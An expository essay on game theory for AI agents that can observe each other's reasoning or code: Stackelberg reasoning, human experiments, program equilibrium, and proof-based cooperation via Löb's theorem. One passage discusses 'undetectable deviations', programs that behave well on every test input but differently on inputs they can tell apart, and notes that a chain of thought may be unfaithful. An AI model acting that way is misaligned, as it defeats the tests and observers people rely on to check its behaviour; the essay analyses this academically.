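# Stackelberg reasoning among AI agents that can observe each other's reasoning

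## Leaders, followers and what it means to observe another agent's reasoning

An agent using Stackelberg reasoning chooses the option that would serve it best if the other agent foresaw that choice and made its own best reply. The method is named after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described a market of two firms in which one fixes its output first and the second adjusts. Between people, this foresight is normally a convenient assumption, because nobody can observe a rival's thoughts, but software agents can actually have it. One program can take another's source code as input and analyze it before acting, and a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) often writes out its reasoning as text that another agent could read.

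This section starts with basic terms from game theory, because whether AI agents can coordinate this way, and what they would need to see of one another to do it, are largely game theory questions.

### Players, payoffs and best replies

Turocy and von Stengel (2003), in *Game Theory*, describe a game as a formal model of a situation in which several *players* choose among *strategies*. Each combination of strategies gives every player a *payoff*, a number that reflects how desirable the outcome is to that player, for whatever reason. A payoff need not be money, and it can include a player's concern for others, so a player who maximises it need not be selfish.

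A player's *best reply* is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other player does. Game theorists call a choice *dominant* if it is the best reply to everything the other player might do, and a player who has one can ignore what the other will do. More often the best reply depends on the other's choice, and then the central idea is the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own. Some games have one such equilibrium, some have several, and others have none unless the players use *mixed strategies*, which means choosing at random with fixed probabilities. An equilibrium is stable, but it can be bad for everyone, and when a game has more than one, the definition doesn't determine which one the players will reach.

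### What the leader gains

In *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, Turocy (2016) works through a small game that the economist Kyle Bagwell used to study leadership. The *leader* and the *follower* each choose S or C. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader plays C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

Suppose first that both choose at the same time. If the follower plays S, the leader gets 6 from C and 5 from S. If the follower plays C, the leader gets 4 from C and 3 from S. C is therefore the leader's dominant choice. The follower has no dominant choice because it wants to match the leader, but it can work out that the leader will play C, so it plays C too. Each gets 4, and (C, C) is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

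Suppose the leader now moves first and the follower sees that move before replying. Game theorists solve such a game by *backward induction*, starting from the last move. If the leader plays S, the follower replies with S because it gets 2 rather than 1. If the leader plays C, the follower replies with C because it gets 4 rather than 3. The leader therefore gets 5 from S and 4 from C, so it plays S. Its payoff rises by 1 and the follower's drops from 4 to 2, although the table is unchanged.

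The leader profits from choosing S, even though S is worse than C against either fixed move of the follower. S benefits the leader only because the follower's move now depends on the leader's, and only if the leader cannot take S back. Once the follower has settled on S, the leader would rather switch to C and collect 6, and a follower who knew that the leader could still switch would expect C and play C itself. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, summarise the general lesson Thomas Schelling drew in 1960 as the requirement that a commitment be irreversible and that the leader communicate it reliably. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, separated two assumptions that earlier models had combined, that one player moves first and that the other sees the move perfectly, and showed that even slight noise in the observation can undo the leader's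 advantage.

A third condition is that the follower cannot commit itself beforehand. If it had already bound itself to play C whatever it saw, the leader would choose between payoffs of 3 and 4 and play C, and the follower would again receive 4.

Huck and Müller tested this prediction with forty economics students at Humboldt University, who played a game of this shape in pairs for five rounds and never met the same opponent twice. With perfect observation, 15 of the 20 leaders chose S in the first round and every follower made the best reply, so 75% of the pairs reached the predicted outcome. Over all five rounds, leaders chose S 77 times out of 100. From the second round on, two followers in each round punished a leader who had played S, giving up two thirds of their own payoff to do so. Huck and Müller attributed much of the leaders' later drift to C to boredom, and suggested a vague concern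 for fairness as another possible cause. The leaders did have an advantage, but it depended on the follower making the best reply instead of punishing them.

Having a leader can benefit the follower too. In an example from Turocy and von Stengel, an internet provider chooses high or low quality and a customer decides whether to buy. If they choose simultaneously, low quality is dominant for the provider, so the customer doesn't buy and each gets a payoff of 1. If the provider first commits to a quality level the customer can see, it chooses high, the customer buys, and each gets 2.

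### Four more games

Four standard games illustrate different ways coordination can fail. Each player again has two options, and the row player's payoff is listed first. The payoffs for Hi-Lo and the Stag Hunt come from *Strong Stackelberg reasoning in symmetric games* (2014), an experimental paper on how people coordinate. Those for the Prisoner's Dilemma come from *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026), a study of programs with full or partial information about one another.

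| Game (first option, second option) | Both first | Row first, column second | Row second, column first | Both second | Result if column sees row's move before replying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-Lo (High, Low) | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Stag Hunt (stag, hare) | 9, 9 | 0, 8 | 8, 0 | 7, 7 | 9, 9 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma (cooperate, defect) | 2, 2 | −1, 3 | 3, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Chicken (swerve, straight) | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |

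In Hi-Lo the players want the same thing, but each has a reason to choose High only if it has a reason to expect the other to choose High, which leads to an endless regress. The Stag Hunt adds risk. Hunting stag together is best for both players, but one who hunts stag alone gets nothing, so with these numbers a player should give up the hare only if it is at least seven-eighths sure that its partner will hunt stag. In the Prisoner's Dilemma defecting is dominant, so two players who each follow their own interest get 0 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. Chicken has two equilibria, in which one driver goes straight and the other swerves. Each driver prefers the one in which it goes straight, and if both hold out for that, they crash.

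The last column shows how perfect observation of the first move changes each game. In Hi-Lo, the row player plays High and the other follows. In the Stag Hunt, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out, the first hunter goes for stag because the second will then want to join. In Chicken, the leader goes straight. The usual example, which *Strategic moves and commitment* also uses, is a driver who removes the steering wheel. An opponent who sees this can only swerve or crash.

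Seeing the other player's action before choosing does not change the outcome of the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defection is the best reply to either action. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with David Hume's two farmers, the first with corn that is ripe today and the second with corn that will be ripe tomorrow. If the second farmer helps today, the first has nothing to gain by returning the help tomorrow, so the second doesn't help and both lose their harvests. A visible *rule* would solve the problem. If the first farmer could bind himself to return help exactly when he receives it, the second would get 2 by helping and 0 by not helping, so he would help. Such a rule is a *conditional commitment*, which makes an agent's action depend on what the other agent does or is.

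### What one AI agent can see of another

The follower in Bagwell's game sees only the leader's finished move. AI agents may also observe each other this way, as when one agent learns that another has placed an order or edited a file. This information is reliable, but it arrives only after the other agent has acted.

An agent may instead see an announced plan. Game theorists call this *cheap talk*, a message that does not directly affect anyone's payoff. The sender can therefore announce a false plan as easily as a true one. A language model's *chain of thought*, the text it writes while working towards an answer or action, looks like better evidence, because the model may have written it without considering that the other agent would read it. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the text is *faithful*, meaning that it reflects what produced the action.

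An agent that can read another's code has access to its entire strategy, including what it would do in situations that never come up. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models write programs to play on their behalf and exchange the code before play, and each program receives the other's source as an input. *Math for AI safety* (2026) contrasts such players with *opaque* ones, who must choose without any view of each other. Duclaux and colleagues use "program" broadly enough to include a neural network's weights (the numbers set by training), and even company bylaws and constitutions. Weights determine a model's behaviour as code does, but an agent can have access to billions of them without understanding them.

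Short of that, an agent may know another only by its past behaviour, either from earlier dealings or from testing it as a black box. Or it may have only some evidence that the two are similar. Duclaux and colleagues mention agents that know only that they come from the same company or model family. They also mention earlier work by Oesterheld and colleagues in which each program sees a single number for how similar the two programs are. If the other player is an exact copy, both will presumably choose the same way, and some philosophers conclude that one should cooperate with a copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Others answer that one's own choice does not cause the copy's choice, so defecting still yields more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, both views still have adherents. Either way, a copy that makes the same choice is not a follower, because it is not responding to the other player's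 choice.

For all these kinds of observation, Duclaux and colleagues ask whether a player can swap its program for another that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent. They call such a swap an *undetectable deviation*. The opponent's reply cannot depend on the difference, so the player is free to take whatever action does best against that reply. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players always have undetectable deviations available, the equilibria in which neither player randomises lead to exactly the same outcomes as in the ordinary game, where neither player can see anything about the other. Test results leave room for such deviations, because a program that behaves well on every test input can do anything on other inputs, provided it can tell the two apart.

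A further problem arises when both agents can observe each other's reasoning, because neither is clearly the leader. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a player with the strategy "do the same as the other" facing an opponent with the strategy "do the opposite". No pair of moves satisfies both strategies. If each player instead intends to imitate the other, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy their strategies, and there is no way to tell from the strategies alone which will occur.

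### Seeing an intention and seeing a commitment

The philosopher David Gauthier called a player *transparent* if others can see its intentions completely. Nobody thinks people are fully transparent, but they often predict one another well enough to count as at least "translucent", as the Stanford Encyclopedia puts it, and firms or countries that have to deliberate in public may be more transparent still. But suppose transparency were perfect, and one player in a Prisoner's Dilemma sees that the other sincerely intends to cooperate. When the second player has to act, it still gets 3 by defecting against a cooperator and only 2 by keeping to its intention. So the first player has little reason to expect cooperation, even though it saw the other's intention correctly.

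A *commitment* is a choice, or a rule for choosing, that the agent can no longer change. The philosopher Peter Danielson asked how to design an agent that would do well in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and treated the agent as a computer program. A conditional strategy is then part of the agent itself, and the agent has no later chance to reconsider it. Code that is certain to run can therefore serve as the leader's move in Bagwell's game, but an announced plan alone cannot. A chain of thought, however honest, also expresses an intention rather than a commitment if the model can keep thinking after the other agent has read it.

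The line between the two is not always sharp. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, the players can rewrite their programs after each round, so the code binds them for only one round. An agent may also bind itself only in part, by ruling out some actions. An AI agent whose operator has blocked certain actions is in roughly this position. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2022) studies leaders who can restrict themselves to some sets of actions but not to others. If the available sets are separate intervals that together cover every action, the leader's payoff lies between what she would get by choosing at the same time as the follower and what she would get with full commitment. With other collections of sets, she may do worse than in any equilibrium of the simultaneous game.

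### The question in dispute

Views differ on whether agents that can observe one another's reasoning can coordinate by anticipating one another's replies, and on how much they must see to do so. One view holds that expecting to be anticipated is enough. An agent that chooses as though the other will foresee its choice and make a best reply will find the good equilibrium in games like Hi-Lo and the Stag Hunt, even if neither agent sees anything. A second view holds that agents need to read each other's decision procedures and make their own actions depend on what they read, since only this makes cooperation possible in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. A third view holds that readability is dangerous, because an agent that expects others to adapt to what they read gains by committing to an action before it has read anything, and in Chicken two agents that both do so will crash.

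## The view that expecting to be anticipated is enough to coordinate

*Strong Stackelberg reasoning in symmetric games* cites experiments published by Bardsley and colleagues in 2010, in which more than 96% of Hi-Lo players chose High. Standard game theory can't explain why. It assumes that each player knows the payoff table and maximises their own payoff, and that all this is *common knowledge*, meaning that each player knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. These assumptions give neither player a reason to expect the other to choose High rather than Low.

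Two simpler arguments for choosing High fail. The first treats the other player's choice as a coin flip, which gives High an average payoff of 1 and Low an average payoff of 0.5. Colman, Pulford and Lawrence (2014) point out in *Explaining Strategic Coordination* that if this argument were sound, the other player could follow it too and would choose High for certain, which contradicts the coin flip. The second argument is that players should aim for (High, High) because it stands out. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert argued in 1989 that this gives a player no reason to aim for an outcome unless they expect the other player to aim for it as well.

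In 1988, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten simply added an axiom that rational players choose the *payoff-dominant equilibrium*, the one that every player prefers to every other equilibrium, which they admitted was a stopgap. Harsanyi gave up the axiom in 1995. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, trace his change of mind to an argument by Robert Aumann about promises. In the Stag Hunt, a player who plans to take the hare still wants its partner to hunt stag, because it then gets 8 rather than 7. It would promise to hunt stag whatever it planned to do, so its partner learns nothing from the promise. An AI agent that merely announces a plan in such a game has the same problem.

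### Choosing as if foreseen

Colman and Bacharach (1997) proposed that players escape the circular reasoning by imagining that the other player will anticipate their choice. Colman (2003), in *Cooperation, psychological game theory, and limitations of rationality in social interaction*, applies this idea to Hi-Lo. A player supposes that its co-player can read its mind and would match whichever option it chose. Matching on High gives the larger payoff, so the player chooses High and expects the co-player, who shares the same faculty of reason, to do the same.

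Let β(s) be player 2's best reply when player 1 chooses s, and let π₁ be player 1's payoff. Player 1's *Stackelberg strategy* is the choice s that maximizes π₁(s, β(s)). Player 2 does the same calculation with the roles reversed. The game is *Stackelberg-soluble* if the two choices form a Nash equilibrium. If they don't, the theory makes no prediction.

Applied to the four games introduced earlier, the calculation gives these results:

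| Game | First option, the reply to it, own payoff | Second option, the reply to it, own payoff | Stackelberg strategy | Payoffs if both use it | Soluble? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-Lo | High, High: 2 | Low, Low: 1 | High | 2, 2 | yes |
| Stag Hunt | stag, stag: 9 | hare, hare: 7 | stag | 9, 9 | yes |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | cooperate, defect: −1 | defect, defect: 0 | defect | 0, 0 | yes |
| Chicken | swerve, straight: 1 | straight, swerve: 4 | straight | 0, 0 | no |

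So the same reasoning that leads two hunters to choose the stag also leads two prisoners to defect. The Prisoner's Dilemma is soluble in the technical sense, but both players would like to avoid the solution. The theory was built to explain how players settle on a good equilibrium, and mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Colman and Bacharach proved two main results. The first is that every game of *common interest* is soluble. In such a game, one outcome gives both players more than any other outcome does, and that outcome is the solution. Let (a, b) be that outcome. If player 1 chooses a, player 2's only best reply is b, since any other reply gives player 2 less. Player 1 then receives its highest possible payoff, so a is its Stackelberg strategy. By the same argument, player 2's is b. Neither player can gain by deviating from (a, b), so it is an equilibrium.

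The second result is that if a game with several equilibria is soluble, its solution is the payoff-dominant one. Suppose best replies are unique, the solution is (a, b), and (c, d) is any other equilibrium in which neither player randomises. Player 1 could have got its (c, d) payoff by choosing c, because d is the best reply to c. It chose a instead, to which the best reply is b, so it must prefer (a, b). Player 2 made the same comparison between b and d, so it prefers (a, b) too.

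The method therefore can't settle Chicken, because the two drivers rank its equilibria in opposite orders. Bagwell's leader-and-follower game isn't soluble either if the players choose at the same time. The leader expects to be foreseen and picks S, hoping for 5. The other player, reasoning in the same way, sees that the leader's best reply to either move is C, so it picks C and hopes for 4. The result is S against C, which gives them 3 and 1 respectively, the lowest payoff in the table for each. Acting as if foreseen can hurt a player when nobody is observing it, which is why the theory needs its equilibrium check.

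### When two replies are equally good

The 1997 version has a gap, which Colman and colleagues illustrate with this game:

| | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays A | 3, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Player 1 plays B | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

If player 1 chooses B, player 2 replies with A and player 1 gets 2. If player 1 chooses A, player 2 gets 2 whatever it does, but its choice determines whether player 1 gets 3 or 0. Player 1 can't predict that choice, so it can't compare A with B.

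The repaired theory, *strong Stackelberg reasoning*, adds the condition that whenever one player strictly prefers one outcome to another, the other player must not be indifferent between them. Two replies that tie for player 2 then also tie for player 1, so it doesn't matter to either player which one player 2 chooses. Colman and colleagues defend the condition by arguing that it fails only if a player is completely indifferent to the other's payoff, which they think never happens in real life.

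That may be fair for people, but a program that only maximises its own score could easily be indifferent in this way. Player 1 would then need to know how the program breaks ties, which it could learn from the program's code but not from the payoff table.

### Two rival explanations

Players might reach (High, High) by other routes, such as *team reasoning*, which Bacharach and the economist Robert Sugden both developed. A player who reasons this way asks what *we* want and then does its part. If the pair's payoff is the sum of the two individual payoffs, the best outcome is (High, High) in Hi-Lo, with a total of 4, and hunting stag together in the Stag Hunt, with a total of 18.

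Team reasoning works because the player evaluates whole combinations of choices, as if the pair were a single agent. Being kind is different. If each Hi-Lo player cared about the total but otherwise reasoned as an individual, the payoffs would become 4 each for (High, High) and 2 each for (Low, Low), and the players would still be unable to settle on High.

Unlike Stackelberg reasoning, team reasoning can also recommend cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation has the highest total payoff. Bacharach and Sugden disagree about what a team reasoner does if the other player may not be one. In Bacharach's version, a team reasoner may cooperate even if it is certain that the other will defect, because with the payoffs used here the pair then gets 2 in total, compared with 0 if both defect. Sugden's team reasoners cooperate only if they have assurance that the other player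 will too.

Colman and colleagues consider the theory's main weakness to be that players no longer maximise their individual payoffs. Gold and Colman are more favourable, arguing that choosing the payoff-dominant outcome is rational for anyone who identifies with the group, though they doubt anyone can show that rationality requires identifying with the group.

*Cognitive hierarchy theory* assumes instead that people reason only a few steps ahead. A Level-0 player chooses at random. A Level-1 player makes the best reply to a Level-0 player, and each higher-level player makes the best reply to players at the levels below it. This explains Hi-Lo easily, since High is the better choice against a random player. But the theory fails in the Stag Hunt. Against a random partner, the stag yields 4.5 on average and the hare 7.5, so Level-1 players take the hare, and so does everyone above them. The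 theory also requires every player to believe that it thinks further ahead than its partner, which can't be true of both.

### What people do in experiments

Colman and Stirk (1998) had 100 people play all 12 symmetric two-by-two games that differ in how the players rank the outcomes. Nine of the games were soluble, including the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma, and three were not, including Chicken. Colman reports that between 78% and 98% of players chose the Stackelberg strategy in the soluble games, and that players showed no significant preference for either strategy in the other three.

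These numbers support the theory less than they seem to. In six of the nine soluble games the Stackelberg strategy was also dominant, so a player had good reason to choose it without considering what the other might foresee. The Stag Hunt is more informative because neither option is dominant. Colman and colleagues report that 79% of the players hunted stag, which counts against cognitive hierarchy theory but fits team reasoning as well as it fits Stackelberg reasoning. The players' own explanations also give the theory little support. The reasons that Colman and Stirk found more often in soluble games were dominance and maximising the joint payoff, neither of which involves being foreseen.

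To tell the theories apart, Colman and colleagues designed 12 games, eight with three options per player and four with four. All but one were asymmetric. All were soluble, none had a dominant choice, and the rival theories usually predicted different choices. In the first game, option A gave the player 3, 1 or 0 depending on the other's choice, B gave 1, 2 or 3, and C gave 2, 1 or 2. B has the highest average, so a Level-1 player picks it. C can lead to the highest joint payoff, 2 for the player and 5 for the other, so a team reasoner picks C. If the other player made the best reply to each option, the player would get 3 from A and 2 from B or C, so a Stackelberg reasoner picks A. Of the 68 people in the first experiment, 28 chose B, 25 chose A and 15 chose C, a split that could have arisen by chance.

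The second experiment repeated the 12 games with 59 new people and added versions in which every payoff was three points higher. Across both experiments, Colman and colleagues estimated the share of choices that came from each kind of reasoning:

| Reasoning | Games with three options | Games with four options |
|---|---|---|
| Level-1 | 37–46% | 46–50% |
| Strong Stackelberg | 31–36% | 17–19% |
| Team | 13–20% | 26–27% |

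The figures for the three-option games involve some guesswork, because two of the theories (counting Level-2 reasoning as a separate one) always recommended the same option and the researchers had to divide those choices between them. They conclude that all three kinds of reasoning play a part. Comparison with chance gives little support for Stackelberg reasoning. In the four-option games, random choice would select the Stackelberg strategy 25% of the time, more often than the participants did. In the three-option games, random choice would select it 33% of the time, and participants in the first experiment chose it 38% of the time before any adjustment.

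The participants also rated possible reasons for their choices. In the first experiment, avoiding a payoff of zero rated highest, averaging 5.56 out of 7, and the reason that the researchers matched with Stackelberg reasoning came second, at 5.44. But that reason described predicting the other person's likely choice and then choosing the best reply to it, whereas a Stackelberg reasoner imagines the other person predicting *its* choice. People who agreed with the statement may have been reasoning in either way.

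Most participants said they had used more than one kind of reasoning in the same game. In the second experiment, 28% of those who started with the reason matched to Stackelberg reasoning said they had switched to avoiding the worst payoff or to Level-1 reasoning. Colman and colleagues attribute this to the mental effort involved. A Stackelberg reasoner has to find the other player's best reply to each of its own options and pick the most profitable option, then do the same from the other player's side and check that the result is an equilibrium. If they are right, the low figures reflect the limits of human working memory more than the method itself, and a program could do the calculation instantly.

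The experiments in *Strong Stackelberg reasoning in symmetric games* returned to symmetric games, with three options and no dominant Stackelberg strategies. The first experiment had 72 people, and the analysis covered ten games, six of them soluble. In the four soluble games whose solution paid each player 3, between 78% and 89% of players chose the Stackelberg strategy. In the two whose solution paid each player only 1, 21% and 39% did. The second experiment had 127 people and 14 games, seven of them soluble. Again, only 28% chose the Stackelberg strategy in the one soluble game whose solution paid 1 each, compared with between 45% and 94% in the other six.

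The researchers interpret this as reluctance to follow Stackelberg reasoning through when it leads to a low payoff. Team reasoning could explain it just as well, because the games with low-payoff solutions were also the only soluble games in which another outcome gave the pair at least as large a total payoff as the solution did.

Better evidence for the theory comes from comparing soluble with insoluble games, because only Stackelberg reasoning predicts a difference between them. In the second experiment, people chose Stackelberg strategies 67% of the time in soluble games and 46% of the time in insoluble ones, a clear difference. In the first, the rates were 65% and 59%, a gap that could have been chance. But the participants' written explanations count against the theory. They mentioned trying to read the other player's mind in 24% of cases in soluble games and 31% in insoluble ones, where,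 under the theory, Stackelberg reasoning gives no guidance.

Some people probably do reason this way in small games, but none of the experiments isolates this reasoning well enough to show how many do.

### Is there a reason to act as if foreseen?

If nobody can see what a player is thinking, its choice has no effect on what the other player does, and it is hard to see why it should choose as though it did. Gold and Colman make a similar complaint about *virtual bargaining*, a theory on which players do what they would have agreed to do if they could have negotiated. They ask why an agreement that nobody made should give anybody a reason to act, and one could also ask why a player should act on foresight that the other player doesn't have.

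Defenders of Stackelberg reasoning have given two different answers. In 1997, Colman and Bacharach suggested that *evidential* decision theory might justify it. An evidential reasoner judges each option by what it should expect to happen if it takes that option, whether or not the option causes it. If two players think alike, one player's choice of High is evidence that the other will choose High too, which makes High the better choice. A *causal* decision theorist counts only what a choice causes, and when players choose simultaneously, neither player's choice affects the other's. According to Gold and Colman, most decision theorists side with causal decision theory and think evidential reasoners confuse correlation with causation.

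Even someone who accepts evidential reasoning faces a further difficulty. If the other player thinks as I do, my choice is evidence that it will make the *same* choice, but Stackelberg reasoning assumes that it will make its *best reply*. In Hi-Lo and the Stag Hunt the two are identical, because the best reply to High is High and the best reply to stag is stag. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they differ, because the best reply to cooperation is defection. Let p be the probability that the other player makes the same choice. With the payoffs used here, cooperation is then worth 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, and defection is worth 3(1 − p), so an evidential reasoner cooperates if p is above two-thirds, while a Stackelberg reasoner defects. Anyone who defends the heuristic by appealing to the players' similarity therefore has to explain why that similarity doesn't also justify cooperation in the Prisoner's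 Dilemma.

The strength of the evidence is also unclear. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that a player who knows nothing else about the other should treat its own choice as a sample of one, which puts the probability of a match at two-thirds. At that probability, a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma above would be indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Colman and colleagues object that people always know something else about others. They add that a choice a player is only considering is arguably not evidence of anything, and the player needs the evidence before it has chosen.

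By 2014 the defence had changed, with Colman and colleagues, and later Gold and Colman, presenting the assumption as a heuristic. Players act as though someone foresees their choice, but they need not believe it. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern similarly analysed games of pure conflict in 1944 by imagining that one player moved first. If both players use the heuristic in a soluble game, each makes the best reply to the other's choice, so neither has cause for regret.

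This is a plausible description of how people think. *Strong Stackelberg reasoning in symmetric games* mentions experiments, published by Weber, Camerer and Knez in 2004, in which one player chose first but the second player couldn't see the choice. The first player still had a small advantage, which suggests that the order of moves alone can lead people to treat an unseen move as though it were visible. But the heuristic doesn't give a player a reason to choose High. It helps only if the other player also uses it or chooses High for another reason, and a player with no reason to expect that still faces the original circular problem.

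### When the other agent really can foresee the choice

Between AI agents, the assumption can be true. If one agent reads another's reasoning before acting, and the agent being read can no longer change its mind, then that agent's choice causes the reader's reply, so even a causal decision theorist can accept the argument. The agent being read is in effect the leader of a sequential game, and it should choose its Stackelberg strategy whether or not the game is soluble. In Bagwell's game, this earns it 5 instead of 4.

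Solubility matters again when it is unclear which agent is reading the other. In a soluble game, each player's Stackelberg strategy is by definition a best reply to the other's. If best replies are unique, the players therefore reach the same outcome whether either one leads or both act as leaders at once. In a game that is not soluble, the outcome depends on who leads, and two agents that both expect to be read can do badly, as in the crash in Chicken.

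The reader doesn't have to be perfect, either. In the Stag Hunt, suppose the partner reads a hunter's plan correctly with probability q and makes its best reply to what it thinks it read. Going for the stag is then worth 9q to the hunter, and going for the hare is worth 7q + 8(1 − q), or 8 − q, so the stag is better if q is above 80%. If the partner decides independently, the hunter has to be more than 87.5% sure that the partner will go for the stag before the stag is the better choice. The threshold is lower with a reader because if the hunter goes for the hare, the partner will probably do the same, which makes the hare worth 7 rather than 8.

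A copy helps even though it doesn't reply to anything, because two agents that run the same program, and know that they do, can each work out what the other will choose. If the program uses Stackelberg reasoning, each can expect the other to play High, and each then has an ordinary reason to play High itself, without needing evidential reasoning.

This leaves whoever wrote the program with the original puzzle, since two copies of a program that always plays Low would also predict each other correctly. A single designer who writes the program for both players can solve it easily, because they are choosing between (High, High) and (Low, Low) and will take the first. But if each player's program has a different designer and the two can't consult each other, the designers are themselves playing Hi-Lo.

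In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the single designer would want the copies to cooperate. Stackelberg reasoning would make both defect, because each copy would assume that the other makes its best reply. A program that always cooperates would do better against its copy, but any other program could exploit it. The designer needs a program that cooperates with its copy and defects against programs that would exploit it, so the program must find out what it is playing against.

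## The view that agents must read and condition on each other's decision procedure

Stackelberg reasoning leads both players to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma because it considers only how the other player will reply to an action. But an agent can also reply to a rule, as the second of Hume's farmers would if the first had bound himself to return help. Supporters of this view conclude that agents need to read each other's decision rules and follow rules that depend on what they read.

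Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, imagine two charitable funds that each have a final $10,000 to give away. Each fund values a dollar spent on global warming at 2 units, a dollar spent cleaning its own town's streets at 3, and a dollar spent on the other town's streets at nothing. If both clean their own streets, each gets 30,000 units, and if both pay for work on global warming, each gets 40,000. But if only one pays for work on global warming, it gets 20,000 and the other gets 50,000, so the funds face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Conitzer and Oesterheld ask whether AI managers with published code could cooperate in this situation.

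The managers can't cooperate if each uses the other's code only to predict the other's action and then makes the best reply, which is always to defect. If each program makes its prediction by running the other, neither finishes, because each needs the other's output first.

### Submitting a program instead of an action

R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 both described programs that read each other's code before playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit Howard with the idea and Moshe Tennenholtz with developing its formal theory in 2004.

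In Tennenholtz's setting, two designers each submit a program. Each program receives the other's source code and outputs an action, and the designers collect the payoffs. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs such that neither designer would gain by submitting a different one. The pair is a Nash equilibrium of the game between the designers, but the actions the programs output need not be an equilibrium of the original game.

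The simplest cooperative example is CliqueBot, described in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014). It compares the other program's code with its own, cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots therefore get 2 each. If one designer switches to any other program, the remaining CliqueBot defects and that designer gets at most 0.

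The same trick can sustain many other outcomes. Each program plays an agreed part if it recognises the other's code, and otherwise punishes the other player as harshly as it can. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce any payoffs that meet two conditions, a kind of result game theorists call a *folk theorem*. The payoffs must be achievable when the players choose independently, with or without randomising, and each player must get at least what it could secure if the others did their worst. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that minimum is 0. One equilibrium therefore has player 1 always cooperating and player 2 cooperating half the time, which gives them 0.5 and 2.5 respectively.

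Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet proved a related result, the *commitment folk theorem*, in 2010. Their "commitment devices" can represent legal contracts or pricing policies as well as software. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) explains that these devices are deterministic, but the players may choose among them at random.

Players can choose their devices at random to create a joint coin flip that neither controls. In Chicken, each driver could pick a device marked 0 or one marked 1 with equal probability. If the marks match, the first driver goes straight and the second swerves. If they differ, the roles are reversed. Each driver gets 2.5 on average, and neither can bias the result while the other's mark is random. A driver who chose any other device would face an opponent going straight and would get at most 1.

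CliqueBot has a serious practical weakness. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy's code makes the other copy defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the code does. A designer could add a list of approved programs, but would have to work out beforehand which to include. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to incompatible cliques at war. The two charitable funds would probably fail CliqueBot's test too, because each fund's code would have parts specific to its own causes.

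### When each program waits for the other

A better program would respond to what the other program *does*, however it is written. But if each program's action depends on the other's, it isn't clear that either action is well defined. Van der Hoek and colleagues looked for pairs of actions that are consistent with both programs' rules. Barasz and colleagues object that there are often either no such pairs or several, as when two programs imitate each other.

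Researchers have found two ways to keep programs from simulating each other forever. A program can prove something about the other program instead of running it, or it can use a simulation that is sure to end.

### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

Critch and colleagues study a program they call DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", which Duclaux and colleagues call DupocBot. It searches all proofs of up to *k* characters for one showing that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Barasz and colleagues' FairBot is the same program with no limit on proof length.

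DupocBot cooperates only after proving that the other program will cooperate, so no program can exploit it by defecting, provided that its proof system proves only true statements. When two DupocBots meet, program 1 seems to need a proof that program 2 will find a proof that program 1 will find a proof, and so on, which suggests that both searches end without a proof and both programs defect. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members what would happen, about 95% predicted defection.

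In fact, both programs cooperate if *k* is large enough. The argument rests on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "there is a proof of P". Löb's theorem states that if a proof system can prove "if □P, then P", it can also prove P itself. Let A be the statement that program 1 cooperates with program 2, and B the statement that program 2 cooperates with program 1. Barasz and colleagues then reason as follows:

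1. Program 2 cooperates if there is a proof of A, so □A implies B. In the same way, □B implies A. Both facts follow directly from the code.
2. If there are proofs of both A and B, then A and B are both true.
3. A proof of "A and B" provides a proof of A and a proof of B.
4. So if there is a proof of "A and B", then "A and B" is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, there is a proof of "A and B". Each program finds the part it needs, and both cooperate.

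The last step relies on Löb's theorem, which has a short proof. Let P stand for "A and B", and let Ψ be a sentence that states "if there is a proof of Ψ, then P". Logicians have a standard method for constructing such self-referring sentences. Suppose there is a proof of Ψ. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove □Ψ, and from Ψ and □Ψ together it can prove P. So □Ψ implies □P. By step 4, □P implies P, so □Ψ implies P. That is what Ψ states, so we have proved Ψ. Since there is now a proof of Ψ, there is also a proof of P. The self-referring sentence replaces the endless chain of proofs about proofs.

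This version ignores the length of the proofs. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. It guarantees cooperation for every length limit *k* above some threshold but doesn't give the threshold.

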